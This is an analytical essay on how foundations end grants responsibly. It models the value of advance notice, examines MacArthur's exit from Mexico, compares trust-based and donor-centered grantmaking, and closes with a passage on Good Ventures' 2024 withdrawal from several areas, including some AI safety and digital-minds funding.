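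A foundation will struggle to be plain with grantees about its plans if it hasn't settled them itself. At one foundation in Kibbe's article, the board had committed to an initiative for five years, but the staff believed it would last ten and told grantees so. The board stopped after five, and only two of the ten grantees could continue the work as planned. *Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives* (Cao Yu, Jhawar and Berman, 2017) draws on interviews with 30 leaders at 17 foundations. One of them, from the Mott Foundation, said a funder should answer "yes," "no" or "we don't know," but never "maybe," because grantees hear "maybe" as hope.

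Funders disagree about how early to tell grantees that their funding may end. Bell and her co-authors warn that telling them too soon can cause needless stress. A Ford Foundation representative told Cao Yu and colleagues that "there is a price to transparency", recalling a period when Ford could tell groups only that it did not know whether it would fund them again. But a grantee in Kibbe's article wanted a warning even before the foundation had decided. The grantee seems to have the better argument, because a group warned early can start looking for money, and the funder can reduce the stress by saying when it will decide.

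Grantees also need help finding other funders. Personal introductions seem to work better than lessons in fundraising. One funder in Kibbe's article had paid for fundraising consultants and doubted that this had worked for any grantee, while another got better results by bringing in new donors itself. *Heading for the Exit?* (Bissell, Jarvis and Christel, 2021) describes a foundation that surveyed its grantees' finances, identified those most at risk and pointed them out to other funders.

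A departing funder may also have provided services the whole field used, such as convening groups, commissioning research or passing on news. No single grantee has the money or the duty to take these over. One funder told Kibbe that its grantees had relied on foundation staff to bring them together, and that in hindsight it was obvious they could not continue alone. Funders who had been through exits advised increasing support for a field's infrastructure while reducing other grants.

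The MacArthur Foundation has turned some of these norms into a procedure. Its staff guide sets different timetables for an "end," an "exit" and a "legacy" phase, the last of which is meant to secure what the work achieved. The guide also tells staff to list every active grant in the area and mark those that pay general operating costs or have lasted ten years or more, so they can see which grantees are likely to have the most trouble replacing the money.

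### How much notice is worth

A simple model shows how notice reduces the harm. Suppose a funder gives a grantee *F* dollars a year. The grantee starts looking for new money the day it learns the funder is leaving, and its replacement income grows at a constant rate from zero to *F* dollars a year over *T* years. The funder keeps paying for *N* years after the announcement, with *N* at most *T*.

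When the payments stop, the grantee has replaced a share *N/T* of the money, so it is short by *F(T−N)/T* a year. The shortfall then shrinks evenly to zero over the remaining *T−N* years, so its average is half its starting size. Multiplying that average by the time it lasts gives the total gap:

*F(T−N)²/(2T)*

For a grant of $800,000 a year that takes two years to replace, the results are:

| Notice | Remaining gap |
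|---|---|
| None | $800,000 |
| Six months | $450,000 |
| One year | $200,000 |
| Eighteen months | $50,000 |
| Two years | $0 |

If a funder gives a year's notice, the first six months save the grantee $350,000 and the last six save it $50,000. A tie-off grant sized to need would then cover the remaining gap of $200,000.

Giving advance notice can also cost the funder nothing. If a foundation knows in January that it will not renew a grant ending in December, it owes the year's payments whether or not it tells the grantee. Waiting until December to tell the grantee increases the grantee's funding gap from $200,000 to $800,000.

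Two years may be too optimistic. David La Piana wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review that an organization often needs two years or more to replace lost funds. If it needs three, the gap after a year's notice is about $533,000. The gap could also be smaller than estimated, because the model assumes that the grantee spends whatever new money it raises before the old grant ends. If replacing the grant takes two years, a grantee that could save all of that money would have $200,000 after a year, exactly enough to cover the gap. But new donors may not want to pay for work that someone else is still funding.

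Some grantees never replace all the money. If new donors eventually supply only a share *q* of it, a gap of *F(1−q)* a year remains. With *q* at 75 percent, the grantee in the example would be short by $200,000 every year. Because the gap is permanent, a tie-off grant can only pay for an orderly reduction in the work. An endowment could close the gap, but at a payout of 5 percent, that would take $4 million.

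The experience of the Beldon Fund, which spent all its money and closed, suggests that *q* is often below one. The fund trained its grantees to raise money from more sources and paid some of them to carry out their plans. Most raised significantly more from individuals and other sources, according to La Piana, but only a few had replaced the lost funding by the end.

### MacArthur's departure from Mexico

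MacArthur began making grants in Mexico in 1984 and closed its program there at the end of 2020. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Wound Down Its Funding in Mexico After 36 Years* counts 1,237 grants worth $230 million, mainly for human rights, reproductive health and migration. The grantees had done nothing to cause the exit. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, explained that the foundation had ended a dozen programs as it turned to a few "big bets," and that three of those programs were central to its work in Mexico.

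MacArthur left Mexico one field at a time. It ended its migration program first, with several tie-off grants. In reproductive health, it spent $17 million between 2015 and 2018 on more than 50 projects to strengthen midwifery. It left human rights last, announcing its final commitment in *Additional $15 Million to Protect Human Rights, Reform Justice System in Mexico*, which also said that its Mexico City office would close in December 2020. Inside Philanthropy's *Who Is Funding Solutions to the Root Causes* had reported the news by late March 2019, so grantees had at least 21 months' public notice.

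MacArthur told grantees about its exit before it told the public. Staff met with or called 80 organizations to give them the news and answer questions, according to Bissell, who had directed the Mexico office, and colleagues. Some grantees found the exit hard to believe, so staff then kept repeating the message and asked other donors to mention it openly. Misunderstandings about the reasons for the exit still persisted.

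MacArthur told Ford, Open Society and other donors which organizations and fields it expected to run short of money, and introduced grantees to them. It also provided an eight-month training program for its own and Ford's human rights grantees. This was a careful exit by the framework's standards. In the model, a grantee that had 21 months' notice and needed two years to replace its funding would face a gap of less than 2 percent of a year's grant. The gap could be larger for a group whose grant ended before the office closed.

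The final $15 million looks less like compensation for the loss once it is broken down. MacArthur set aside $5 million over two years for work on criminal justice and Mexico's new prosecutor's office. The other $10 million created Acento, a Mexican fund for local human rights groups. MacArthur had found that donors' money was concentrated in Mexico City and in large, established organizations, so Acento gives preference to small groups elsewhere. According to Castells Carrión's *ACENTO*, the fund reserves half its funding for groups that have annual funds of less than $13,000 or have never had funding. The $10 million therefore probably went mostly to groups that had never depended on MacArthur.

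Acento may have been the best use of the money. The fund chose 17 groups from more than 400 applications in its first round and later supported 69 groups in 25 of Mexico's 32 states. But running costs took 55 percent of its spending in 2022 and 30 percent in 2023, which is a lot for a fund meant to pass money on. Those costs may include help for groups that had never managed a grant. An established group in Mexico City that lost its MacArthur grant would have gained little from Acento.

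Acento itself had to prepare for losing its founder. MacArthur's $10 million grant was meant to last five years, at $2 million a year, although the foundation now lists it as covering seven. In 2025, the Ford Foundation approved $1,065,000 in general support over three years, or $355,000 a year, about 18 percent of MacArthur's original annual rate. Open Society and the Wellspring Philanthropic Fund have also given Acento money for particular causes, so it has probably replaced a larger share than that, but it would need other large donors to stay the same size.

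The midwifery program had a similar weakness. Its evaluation, published by the MacArthur Foundation, found growing momentum for professional midwifery, but concluded that Mexico still lacked the policies and money to maintain the gains. Even when a final burst of spending achieves a great deal, it can leave work that nobody is ready to pay for.

Most of what we know about this exit comes from people who worked for MacArthur. Their accounts don't show how the 80 organizations fared in the following years, so although the exit followed good procedure, its results are unmeasured.

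### What funders and grantees report

Grantees elsewhere describe exits much less favorably than funders do. For *Foundation Exits*, Behrens and Gordillo (2019) surveyed both groups on behalf of the Johnson Center for Philanthropy at Grand Valley State University in Michigan. In spring 2018, they emailed 407 members of Independent Sector, a US association of foundations and nonprofits. Seventeen foundations and 26 nonprofits completed the survey. The researchers also interviewed four foundation employees and two nonprofit employees.

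Nearly 80 percent of the nonprofits that answered questions about an exit said it had harmed their work, and more than 60 percent had reduced or ended programs, though only a third had considered themselves dependent on the foundation. One interviewee's organization had received steady funding for eight or nine years, then got less than three months' notice that it would end. The organization changed its staffing and programs and began emergency fundraising, and the interviewee thought the fallout had probably cost more than the grant was worth.

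The two groups gave very different accounts of how foundations leave:

| | Foundations | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation used grantees' feedback | Nearly half | About a fifth |
| The foundation helped build grantees' capacity | 64% | 6% |
| The grant agreement mentioned the exit | 53% | 6% |
| Most common length of notice | Two to three years | One year or less |
| The foundation was transparent about the process | Fewer than half | Nearly three-quarters |

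Few grantees thought the foundation had listened to them, but many thought it had been open with them (last row), so they were not more critical on every point. All four foundation interviewees said grantees had influenced the exit, but none could say that feedback had changed it.

Foundations may exaggerate how well they behave, but the gap between their answers and the nonprofits' could have other causes. Behrens and Gordillo could not match nonprofits with the foundations that had left them, so the two groups were probably describing different exits. Foundations that had thought carefully about leaving and nonprofits that had a bad experience may also have been more willing to answer. Only 18 nonprofits answered the questions about exits, so "about a fifth" means four of them. Even if those 18 had been a random sample, the true share harmed could be anywhere from about 55 to 91 percent.

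Kibbe's interviews better explain what goes wrong. Her interviewees said exits were hardest when the funder had led the field itself, given far more than anyone else, or left sooner than grantees expected. One funder said its central role had made it harder to attract others, who assumed it was already handling the problem. Funders advised their peers to share leadership from the start, reduce support over several years, and let grantees decide how to spend capacity-building money. Grantees advised other nonprofits to assume that even their most loyal supporter might leave, avoid depending on a few funders, and negotiate for a flexible final grant. They also warned that partners may become competitors when a shared funder leaves.

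Kibbe found her interviewees partly through one another's recommendations, and she did not claim that they were representative. Her employer, which was spending down its assets, also commissioned the Johnson Center's study, so much of this research comes from one foundation's effort to exit responsibly. The other interview studies have similar limits. Cao Yu and her co-authors interviewed only a handful of people who had been through a complete exit of the kind they were studying.

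The main weakness of these studies is that they have no comparison group. An organization that loses a large grant will usually be worse off, even if the funder leaves carefully. Showing that the norms help would require comparing careful exits with careless ones and following the grantees for several years. Kibbe found only one foundation that had evaluated an exit afterward, and it did not share the report outside the foundation. Four years later, Bissell and her co-authors had still not seen a funder return to measure the effects of leaving a field.

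A foundation leaving 60 similar grantees could run a fair test at little cost. It could give each a final grant of the same size, paying 30 chosen at random in a lump sum and the others in installments over two years. Three years later, tax filings would show which group had more revenue and more organizations still operating. Until someone does this, the case for long notice rests mostly on reasoning like the model above. That reasoning is fairly strong, because it assumes only that finding new money takes time. The case for exit consultants, training programs and closing conferences is weaker.

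### Should the norms hold when the cause is misconduct?

Nearly all of this advice assumes that the funder is leaving for its own reasons. *Conceptualizing responsible exits in conservation philanthropy*, by Le Cornu, Gruby and colleagues, is an exception. It draws on interviews with 47 people with experience at 36 foundations that fund ocean conservation, and lists 52 recommended practices. Its category of "forced" exits, which tend to be abrupt, includes those caused by a grantee's mismanagement of funds. The interviewees agreed that not every practice suits every exit, but the study did not determine which practices suit which exits.

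The case for suspending the norms is that notice and a flexible final grant would give more money and time to people who have already abused both. A foundation that paid another $800,000 to a charity whose director was stealing from it would fail in its duty to ensure that the money serves a charitable purpose. Long notice could also keep an abusive director in charge of the people who complained.

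But most of the people an abrupt exit would hurt did nothing wrong, and a scandal makes it harder to replace the money quickly. If other funders become wary and the grantee needs four years instead of two, the gap with no notice doubles from $800,000 to $1.6 million. The grantee will probably also replace a smaller share of the money in the end. A charity's clients and junior staff therefore need notice more after a scandal, even though funders are then less willing to give it.

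A funder can meet much of that need without trusting the grantee's leaders. It could stop unrestricted payments at once and spend six months of funding on payroll, an audit or the transfer of clients to another charity. Where possible, it would pay suppliers or the new charity directly. If the accusation is still unproven, suspending the grant is enough for now.

A funder that leaves over misconduct should explain its exit just as plainly as any other, though this is harder to do. Bissell and her co-authors advise funders to say when their exit has nothing to do with a grantee's performance, so that other funders don't leave too. A funder responding to misconduct cannot honestly give that reassurance. If reassurance becomes customary, other funders will also notice when it is missing, and a vague statement about "changing priorities" will no longer protect the grantee. Stating what the funder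 knows and what it has not established would at least keep rumors from exaggerating a small offense.

A foundation can settle much of this in advance. Under the framework's first element, funders say at the outset what would make them leave, including misconduct if they choose. A grant agreement could provide for a year's notice if the foundation changes strategy and immediate suspension for theft, with a fixed sum to protect staff and clients in either case. Grantees would then know what to expect, and the foundation would not have to design its policy in a hurry when reporters call.

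## Donor-centered and trust-based grantmaking when a grantee becomes a liability

A foundation that sets its exit terms in advance has to decide whether a grantee's unpopularity is ever a good enough reason to stop funding it. Advocates of trust-based grantmaking tend to think a funder should stand by the groups it has chosen, while those in the donor-centered tradition leave the decision to the donor. Both sides write mainly about choosing and supervising grantees in ordinary times, so readers have to infer their views on a grantee in trouble from their general principles.

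### The case for trusting grantees

According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the trust-based approach took its present form in 2020, when a small group of funders launched a campaign for it. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *Six Practices of Trust-Based Grantmaking* lists the campaign's recommendations for funders: give multi-year unrestricted money, take responsibility for researching possible grantees, cut paperwork, communicate openly, act on grantees' feedback and offer help beyond money.

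The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project (2024) argues that nonprofit leaders live with their mission every day and are "much better equipped than we are" to decide how to spend a grant. For example, a shelter whose boiler fails in January can't repair it with a grant restricted to a new playground. The Project therefore considers unrestricted funding less risky than restricted funding.

Grantees also carry more of the risk. When a funder changes its mind, the grantee may have to close programs, while the funder still has its endowment. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Even in an Era of Trust-Based Philanthropy, Grantees Can’t Trust Funders* (2024), an opinion article prompted by the funder Wellspring's decision to wind down, criticizes most discussions of trust for considering only whether the funder trusts the grantee.

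*What Critics Are Getting Wrong About Trust-Based Philanthropy* (Salehi, 2024) denies that the approach means giving money with no strings attached. Salehi, who helps run the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project, writes that funders and grantees should be accountable to each other and to the communities they serve.

Many funders have adopted the name "trust-based" without its most demanding practice, multi-year unrestricted grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trust-Based Philanthropy Is Not on Trial*, by Salehi and two other advocates, cites a 2025 study in which six in ten foundations embraced trust-based approaches. But the Chronicle reported that in the Project's own polling, only about a third of members made most of their grants both multi-year and unrestricted. A long commitment helps a grantee through a year of bad press, whereas a shorter report form only saves it some work.

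### The case for the donor's judgment

The donor-centered tradition starts from donor intent, the purpose for which someone gave the money. Trustees are responsible for that purpose, so they may not hand control of it to grantees, however well informed the grantees are.

Courts sometimes enforce donor intent against a cautious institution, which can protect an unpopular cause. The chemist Ezra Totton left money to the University of Iowa for scholarships for Black science students. The university asked to replace race with another criterion because the original terms had become legally risky. In June 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court held that any change must remain consistent with Totton's charitable purposes, according to Mondaq's *Modifying Donor-Restricted Endowments Offered By Educational And Other Not-for-Profit Institutions*. But the court agreed that the university could seek a change before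 a court had declared the terms unlawful.

Donor-centered funders also hold that a giver remains responsible for how the money is used. The Philanthropy Roundtable, a US donors' association, applies this to boards. Its *Donor Intent Watch* discusses a lawsuit at the Winthrop Rockefeller Foundation in Arkansas, in which four trustees claim, among other things, that trust-based practice violates the founder's intent. The association's writer argues that a board has legal duties that "cannot – and should not – be fully shared with others." The court has twice refused to block the new board members and president, but has not tried the case on its merits. Salehi and her co-authors call the case a board power struggle and describe the choice between trust and oversight as a "false binary".

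Finally, donors claim the freedom not to fund what they don't believe in. The Philanthropy Roundtable warns that demands for funders to give up power could threaten "philanthropic freedom". Funders outside the conservative movement claim this freedom too. In April 2025, the MacArthur Foundation and 20 other funders and philanthropy groups responded to federal pressure by asserting a First Amendment right to give according to their "own distinct values" (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *70-Plus Foundations ‘Meet the Moment’ and Pledge to Increase Their Grants*, 2025).

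Advocates of donor-centered and trust-based grantmaking agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. The Roundtable tells donors to consider general operating support and multi-year grants for groups that share their mission. It objects mainly to the racial equity agenda and the transfer of power that it associates with the trust-based label. Inside Philanthropy's *Five Questions We Should Be Asking About Trust-Based Philanthropy* points out that conservative funders have supported think tanks in much the same way for decades. The remaining dispute is about who has the final say when funder and grantee disagree.

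### What MacKenzie Scott's grants show

The best evidence on large unrestricted gifts comes from the billionaire MacKenzie Scott's giving. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) reports the last stage of a three-year study by the Center for Effective Philanthropy. The Center surveyed 813 nonprofits that had received a gift between 2020 and early 2024 (a 43 percent response rate) and 243 foundation leaders. It also compared recipients' tax filings with those of nonprofits similar in size, field and revenue sources.

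The median gift was $5 million, or 77 percent of the recipient's budget for the previous year. Recipients mostly spent it slowly. Those that got their money in 2020 had spent a median of 60 percent by mid-2024. Two years after the gift, recipients' expenses had grown by a median of nearly 50 percent, against about 25 percent in the comparison group. They also held twice as many months of expenses in reserve.

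A gift worth 77 percent of a year's budget covers about nine months of expenses, so some increase in reserves was inevitable unless the recipient spent the money at once. Still, the filings show that most recipients had not wasted the money or become dependent on it within two years.

Sixty-two percent of foundation leaders named a funding cliff, a sudden shortage once the gift ran out, as one of the main drawbacks of Scott's approach, and 53 percent thought other funders might conclude that recipients no longer needed their support. But only 7 percent of the nonprofits expected a lot of difficulty covering the continuing costs, though another 21 percent expected some. Half said fundraising had become easier, and 13 percent said it had become harder.

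Seven percent of recipients said a funder had explicitly told them it was leaving because of Scott's gift. The true share is probably higher, since funders rarely have to explain why they leave, but about 70 percent of recipients believed they had lost no funders.

None of this shows how a funder should treat a controversial grantee. Scott's team had looked for stable finances, long track records and experienced leaders, and the comparison group was not matched on leadership quality. The researchers couldn't check whether recipients with problems were less likely to answer. Those that did answer might hope for another gift, especially since Scott made repeat grants in 2025, when she gave away $7.17 billion, according to Panorama Global. The center had received $10 million from Scott, although other donors paid for the study. Above all, Scott gave the money without conditions on its use, so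 the study could not compare funders that stayed through a scandal with funders that left.

The study suggests that funders can prepare a grantee for trouble by helping it build reserves. A grantee with nine months of reserves can keep operating for about as long as one given nine months' notice that its funding will end, and it already has the money. One leader in the study, whose organization faced political threats to its existence, said the gift had given it "a fighting chance". Researchers could test this by comparing recipients that later had a scandal with similar groups that had a scandal but no such gift.

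### Fraud, an accusation and an unpopular opinion

Suppose a foundation gives $300,000 a year in unrestricted support to a group that helps people find work after prison. The grant has 18 months left.

In the first case, the group's finance director admits moving $90,000 of the grant into her own account. Both schools would stop payments and try to recover the money, and legally they would have little choice. The National Center for Family Philanthropy advises that a funder must seek the money's return or other corrective action as soon as it learns of embezzlement. Trust-based advocates don't claim to be exempt from such duties. They might be quicker to resume funding under new management, as Needmor did with ACORN, but the donor-centered view allows that too.

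The answer would change if nobody had stolen anything. The Council of Michigan Foundations distinguishes fraud and theft, which are intentional, from mismanagement, where someone loses money by accident. If a bookkeeping error had sent the $90,000 to the wrong program, an unrestricted grant would normally cover the expense. The foundation would probably have nothing to recover, but it would have reason to pay for a better bookkeeper.

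In the second case, a former employee tells a newspaper that the group's director harassed her, and he denies it. The trust-based principles treat "the grantee" as one party, so they don't help the foundation decide which of the two to trust, and the director controls what the foundation hears. A trust-based funder would probably keep paying and offer to fund an independent investigation. A donor-centered funder could do the same, but it could also decide not to renew, or pause payments if the agreement allowed it, without needing to believe the accusation.

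A simple calculation shows how the two might reach different decisions from the same evidence. Let *p* be the chance that the accusation is true. If it is true, continuing to pay does harm *H*, because the director stays in charge. If it is false, pausing does harm *L* to an innocent group. As long as the foundation keeps paying, the association also costs it *R* in reputation and staff time, whether the accusation is true or false. The expected cost of continuing is *pH + R*, and the expected cost of pausing is *(1 − p)L*, so the foundation should pause when

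*p > (L − R)/(H + L)*

Suppose *H* is $300,000 and *L* is $200,000. A foundation that ignores its own reputation should pause if the chance of guilt is above 40 percent. If it counts $100,000 for its reputation, the threshold falls to 20 percent. If it counts more than $200,000, it should pause even when it is certain the director is innocent.

A trust-based funder would give little weight to damage to its own reputation, while a donor-centered funder may give it as much weight as it likes. Ignoring it completely would be a mistake, because a funder's loss of standing can hurt its other grantees, as happened at Komen.

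In the third case, nobody accuses the group of misconduct. After a notorious murder, it campaigns lawfully to abolish life sentences, and angry callers ask the foundation why it is paying for this. A trust-based funder would usually keep supporting the group, on the grounds that it understands criminal justice better than the callers do. A donor who believes in life sentences could justifiably stop funding the group after the 18 months he promised, because requiring him to continue would create a permanent duty to finance views he rejects. He should still pay for the full 18 months, because the group hired people who depend on that money.

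It is harder to defend a donor who agrees with a group, or has no opinion, and stops funding it only because of pressure from a campaign. A foundation can test its motives by asking whether it would have stopped funding the group if nobody had noticed the campaign.

Trust-based funders also have limits on which groups they will support. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *Demystifying TBP Session #3* advises assessing how well a grantee's values match the funder's, so a funder committed to racial equity would presumably drop a group that began campaigning against it. Some trust-based funders also worry about exposure. By April 2025, 79 funders had signed the Project's 2025 pledge to increase grants, and ten of them did not want their names published.

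### Undetected misconduct and critics who choose the grantees

Dan Goldenberg, who runs the Call of Duty Endowment, a funder of job placement for veterans, thinks trust lets bad management go unnoticed. His article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *My Organization Nixed Trust-Based Philanthropy. Here’s What We Discovered* (2024), describes a well-known nonprofit that violated the intent of a grant through financial incompetence. The endowment found the problem, which shocked other donors because they had never checked. Funders quoted by Alliance magazine had similar complaints. One did not know that a grantee had dismissed its chief executive, and the bank Citi learned of another grantee's long-running troubles only when the grantee closed.

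Goldenberg's endowment now makes restricted one-year grants and verifies results every quarter. The average cost of placing a veteran in a job fell from more than $1,200 in 2013 to $618 in 2022. Monitoring may have helped, but the endowment also selected stronger grantees and coached their leaders, so the figures don't show how much of the drop came from monitoring. Its average grantee has received money for more than seven years in a row, so a donor can evidently demand results and still provide long-term support.

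Trust-based funders reply that they do their checking at the start. The Honnold Foundation, which funds renewable energy, vets extensively and makes a one-year grant before it commits for longer, its director wrote in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *End Donor Dominance* (2024). That is sensible, but first-year vetting can't detect a theft that happens two years later. The Project also encourages funders to move away from scrutinizing budgets and governance, which is where the problems were at both ACORN and the Humane Society.

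More paperwork might not have helped, since federal agencies had missed ACORN's poor records in their routine grant monitoring. Annual audits and confidential conversations with staff would have a better chance of finding such problems, and a funder can ask for both without restricting how the grantee spends the money.

Donor-centered grantmaking has a different weakness. Critics can raise *R* by calling trustees, organizing boycotts and asking politicians for an inquiry, even though none of this changes whether a director is guilty or a campaign is lawful. A foundation that leaves whenever the association becomes uncomfortable lets its critics decide which grantees it drops. Each success also teaches critics that pressure works, which makes the other grantees less secure.

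The best donor-centered reply is that donors are also free to resist pressure to drop a grantee, and those with firm convictions often do. This defends donors who act on their beliefs, but not those who act for their own comfort. Foundations can't simply ignore critics, because critics are sometimes right. Ford didn't learn that it had an incomplete picture of its grantees at Durban until a journalist attacked the foundation.

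### Possible compromises

**Multi-year grants with stated grounds for termination** protect a grantee for a fixed time and let the donor leave afterward. The Marguerite Casey Foundation now covers a quarter of its grantees' budgets for five years, according to Newsday. If a controversy is equally likely at any point during a grant, a group will have an average of two and a half years of funding left on a five-year grant, compared with six months on a one-year grant.

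A grant's length means little if the agreement lets the foundation cancel at its "sole discretion". A better agreement would list the grounds for cancelling, such as theft, loss of charitable status or refusal to investigate a serious complaint, and say that criticism of the grantee's lawful work is not one of them. It could also say how each side will tell the other about changes of plan. A grantee quoted in the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *Here’s Why Trust Goes Deeper Than Unrestricted Funding* wished it had agreed this with its funder at the start. Donors may resist a five-year promise because it also binds them to a grantee that turns out to be mediocre, though Honnold's trial year reduces that risk.

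**Pooled funds** combine money from several donors under one committee. Suppose ten donors each contribute $100,000, and the committee gives $200,000 to the former prisoners' group. Each donor's share of the unpopular grant is $20,000, and if one donor leaves, the pool shrinks by only a tenth. But the group depends on one committee when it might have had ten separate funders. If the committee drops it, the group loses all ten donors' support at once, without one donor's exit having to prompt the others'. A pool protects a grantee best when the grantee also has money from elsewhere and no single donor dominates the committee.

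**Intermediaries** are organizations that take a donor's money and pass it on. They can know local groups better than a distant foundation does, and they put some distance between the donor and a controversial grant, but the donor gives up control. With a donor-advised fund, for example, the donor recommends grants from an account at a public charity, but the charity owns the money. Kohout (2026), in *New Lawsuit Tests The Limits Of Donor-Advised Fund Advisory Privileges*, describes a suit against WaterStone, a Christian charity that suspended a donor's son from advising a $21 million fund. WaterStone replied that its agreement gave it ultimate control. The case was still open in late June 2026.

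The same arrangement can also hurt a grantee, since a cautious intermediary may refuse a grant the donor would gladly have made. A foundation should therefore ask an intermediary how it handles controversy before sending it money.

**A written controversy policy** would settle the procedure before anyone is angry. The Council of Michigan Foundations' guidance deals with mismanagement, fraud and theft, so a foundation would have to add accusations against leaders and unpopular opinions. For the former prisoners' group, a policy might work like this:

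- Within a week, a program officer asks the group's board for its account, and payments already due go ahead unless there is evidence of theft or danger to people.
- Within 30 days, staff write down what they know, what remains unproven and whether the foundation would leave if nobody had complained.
- The board votes on any early termination, and the foundation gives the grantee its reasons in writing.

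The delay gives the facts time to emerge, and the written reasons make it harder for a foundation to present a decision made out of fear as a strategic one. The policy also avoids the flaw in Komen's rule, because an accusation or inquiry starts the process but doesn't decide the outcome.

Publishing the policy would let grantees rely on it. Aaron Horvath argues that donors should perhaps meet a higher standard of disclosure because the tax code subsidizes their giving. But critics would also read the policy, and might aim their complaints at whatever it lists as grounds for ending support. The board could also change the policy under pressure, unless the foundation puts the main protections into its grant agreements, which it can't change without the grantee's consent.

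## Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas in 2024 and partial return in 2025

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of the money for AI safety, stopped funding several areas of work. It didn't accuse any grantee of misconduct or publish a list of the areas, and one grantee publicly disputed its account of the decision. In October 2025 it reopened some of those areas to funding.

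### How much of AI safety depends on one donor

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, plan to give away their fortune in their lifetimes through Good Ventures. The foundation had $7.94 billion in assets in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. It has no full-time staff and relies on recommendations from Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving to reflect its work with other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university center that studies philanthropy, that she had always hoped the organization would serve donors besides her and Moskovitz.

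Those donors still provide a minority of the money. They accounted for about 15 percent of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. In 2025 they gave over $200 million of a total above $1 billion, or roughly a fifth, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Their giving doubled, but Good Ventures also gave more, so its share fell only slightly.

Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a machine-compiled reference page, gives the only available estimate of Coefficient's share of the field: about 60 percent of "external" funding, which apparently means money from outside the AI companies. The estimate is unverified and probably predates the 2025 growth. If it is roughly right, other outside funders would have to give two and a half times as much as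 they do now to replace Coefficient completely.

A second very large donor seemed to be emerging until November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founders' philanthropy ended. Moskovitz later wrote that he had seen FTX as the start of a more varied group of funders, and that its disappearance left him fixated on the lack of variety.

Some grantees also have reasons to avoid the main funder. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, wrote that two AI safety organizations, ARC and METR, had tried not to take Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. They therefore took a large share of other donors' money, which left less for groups that Open Philanthropy had turned down.

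### The announcement

Good Ventures said it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It had already notified the grantees most directly affected, and it apologized to them. It said rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin" and that it wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders believed in and had time for. It also no longer planned to enter new causes in the near term.

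Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, shared the news on June 14. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) apologized for the "negative surprise" to grantees and for not anticipating it better. He called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk and invited other donors to get in touch.

Good Ventures did not give a dollar figure for the exits, but they were probably worth less than $30 million a year. Five percent of the foundation's 2024 expenses, which ProPublica lists as $377 million, would be about $19 million. Open Philanthropy's figures suggest that Good Ventures accounted for about $570 million of the money raised or directed that year, and 5 percent of that would be about $28 million.

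A small percentage of Good Ventures' budget could be most of the money in a small field. If Good Ventures provided $4 million of a field's $5 million annual income, its departure would cut the field's income by 80 percent and Good Ventures' total giving by less than 1 percent.

Donors who wanted to fill the gaps first had to identify them. Berger gave one example, research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. He described it as an area his staff had hoped to explore, so Good Ventures was at least partly declining to enter the field rather than leaving it. Readers of his post worked out other areas from what grantees had told them: wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp and insects, and parts of the rationality community, a network of people interested in better reasoning and, often, in the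 dangers of AI.

Some readers assumed that Good Ventures was moving money from animals to AI. Berger replied that the farm animal welfare budget was not changing, that money previously spent on shrimp would go to other farm animals, and that some of the exits were in AI.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered questions in online comments. Many readers concluded that he was protecting his reputation. He replied that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame," because funding a cause also caused him stress and used up energy, attention and political influence, which he considered "more finite than capital." He has since deleted his account, and the comments now appear as anonymous, according to *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode about the exit.

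He was most reluctant to spend them on causes he wasn't convinced by. Insect welfare took little money, but after long thought he still wasn't persuaded that it deserved support ahead of chickens, cows and pigs. He believed in his national political work, so he was more willing to live with the fear of retribution for it.

Research on digital minds troubled him for a different reason. He thought digital minds deserved moral concern and hoped someone would fund the research, but he worried that it would lead people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He thought another donor could fund the work and also take part in the public debate about it.

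Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did. In 2019 he and Tuna funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work, but Moskovitz wrote that people in the city still blamed him for the group's support of Boudin, although he had not voted for Boudin himself. He had once proposed endowing an independent grantmaker so that its choices would not reflect on him, but his staff persuaded him that critics would blame him anyway.

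Habryka thought Moskovitz didn't have to take on the burden of defending every grant. Billionaires buy yachts without defending each purchase, he argued, and Moskovitz could fund useful work the same way. The Boudin episode is evidence against this, because the criticism came whether or not Moskovitz engaged with it, though he could still have ignored it.

The two explanations, limited attention and reputation, overlap considerably because answering a grant's critics, or worrying about them, takes up the donor's attention. Moskovitz agreed with a summary by Habryka that mentioned both his public reputation and other burdens, then withdrew his agreement when readers took it to mean reputation alone. His comments leave little doubt that reputation was one of his reasons. He also described a moral objection that would remain even if nobody were watching, which was that he did not want to discover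 again that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed.

### Habryka's charge and the replies

Lightcone operates LessWrong, a discussion website at the center of the rationality community. Habryka argued that Good Ventures had misdescribed its decision. He wrote that it was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" among people who shared its aims.

Whether Good Ventures stopped funding a field or objected to being associated with it matters to groups that do several kinds of work. A group that studies both AI safety and digital minds could still get a grant for its AI safety research if Good Ventures had only stopped funding work on digital minds. If Good Ventures objected to the association, the group would lose all its Good Ventures funding, and other groups would have reason to avoid digital minds even in work that Good Ventures did not pay for.

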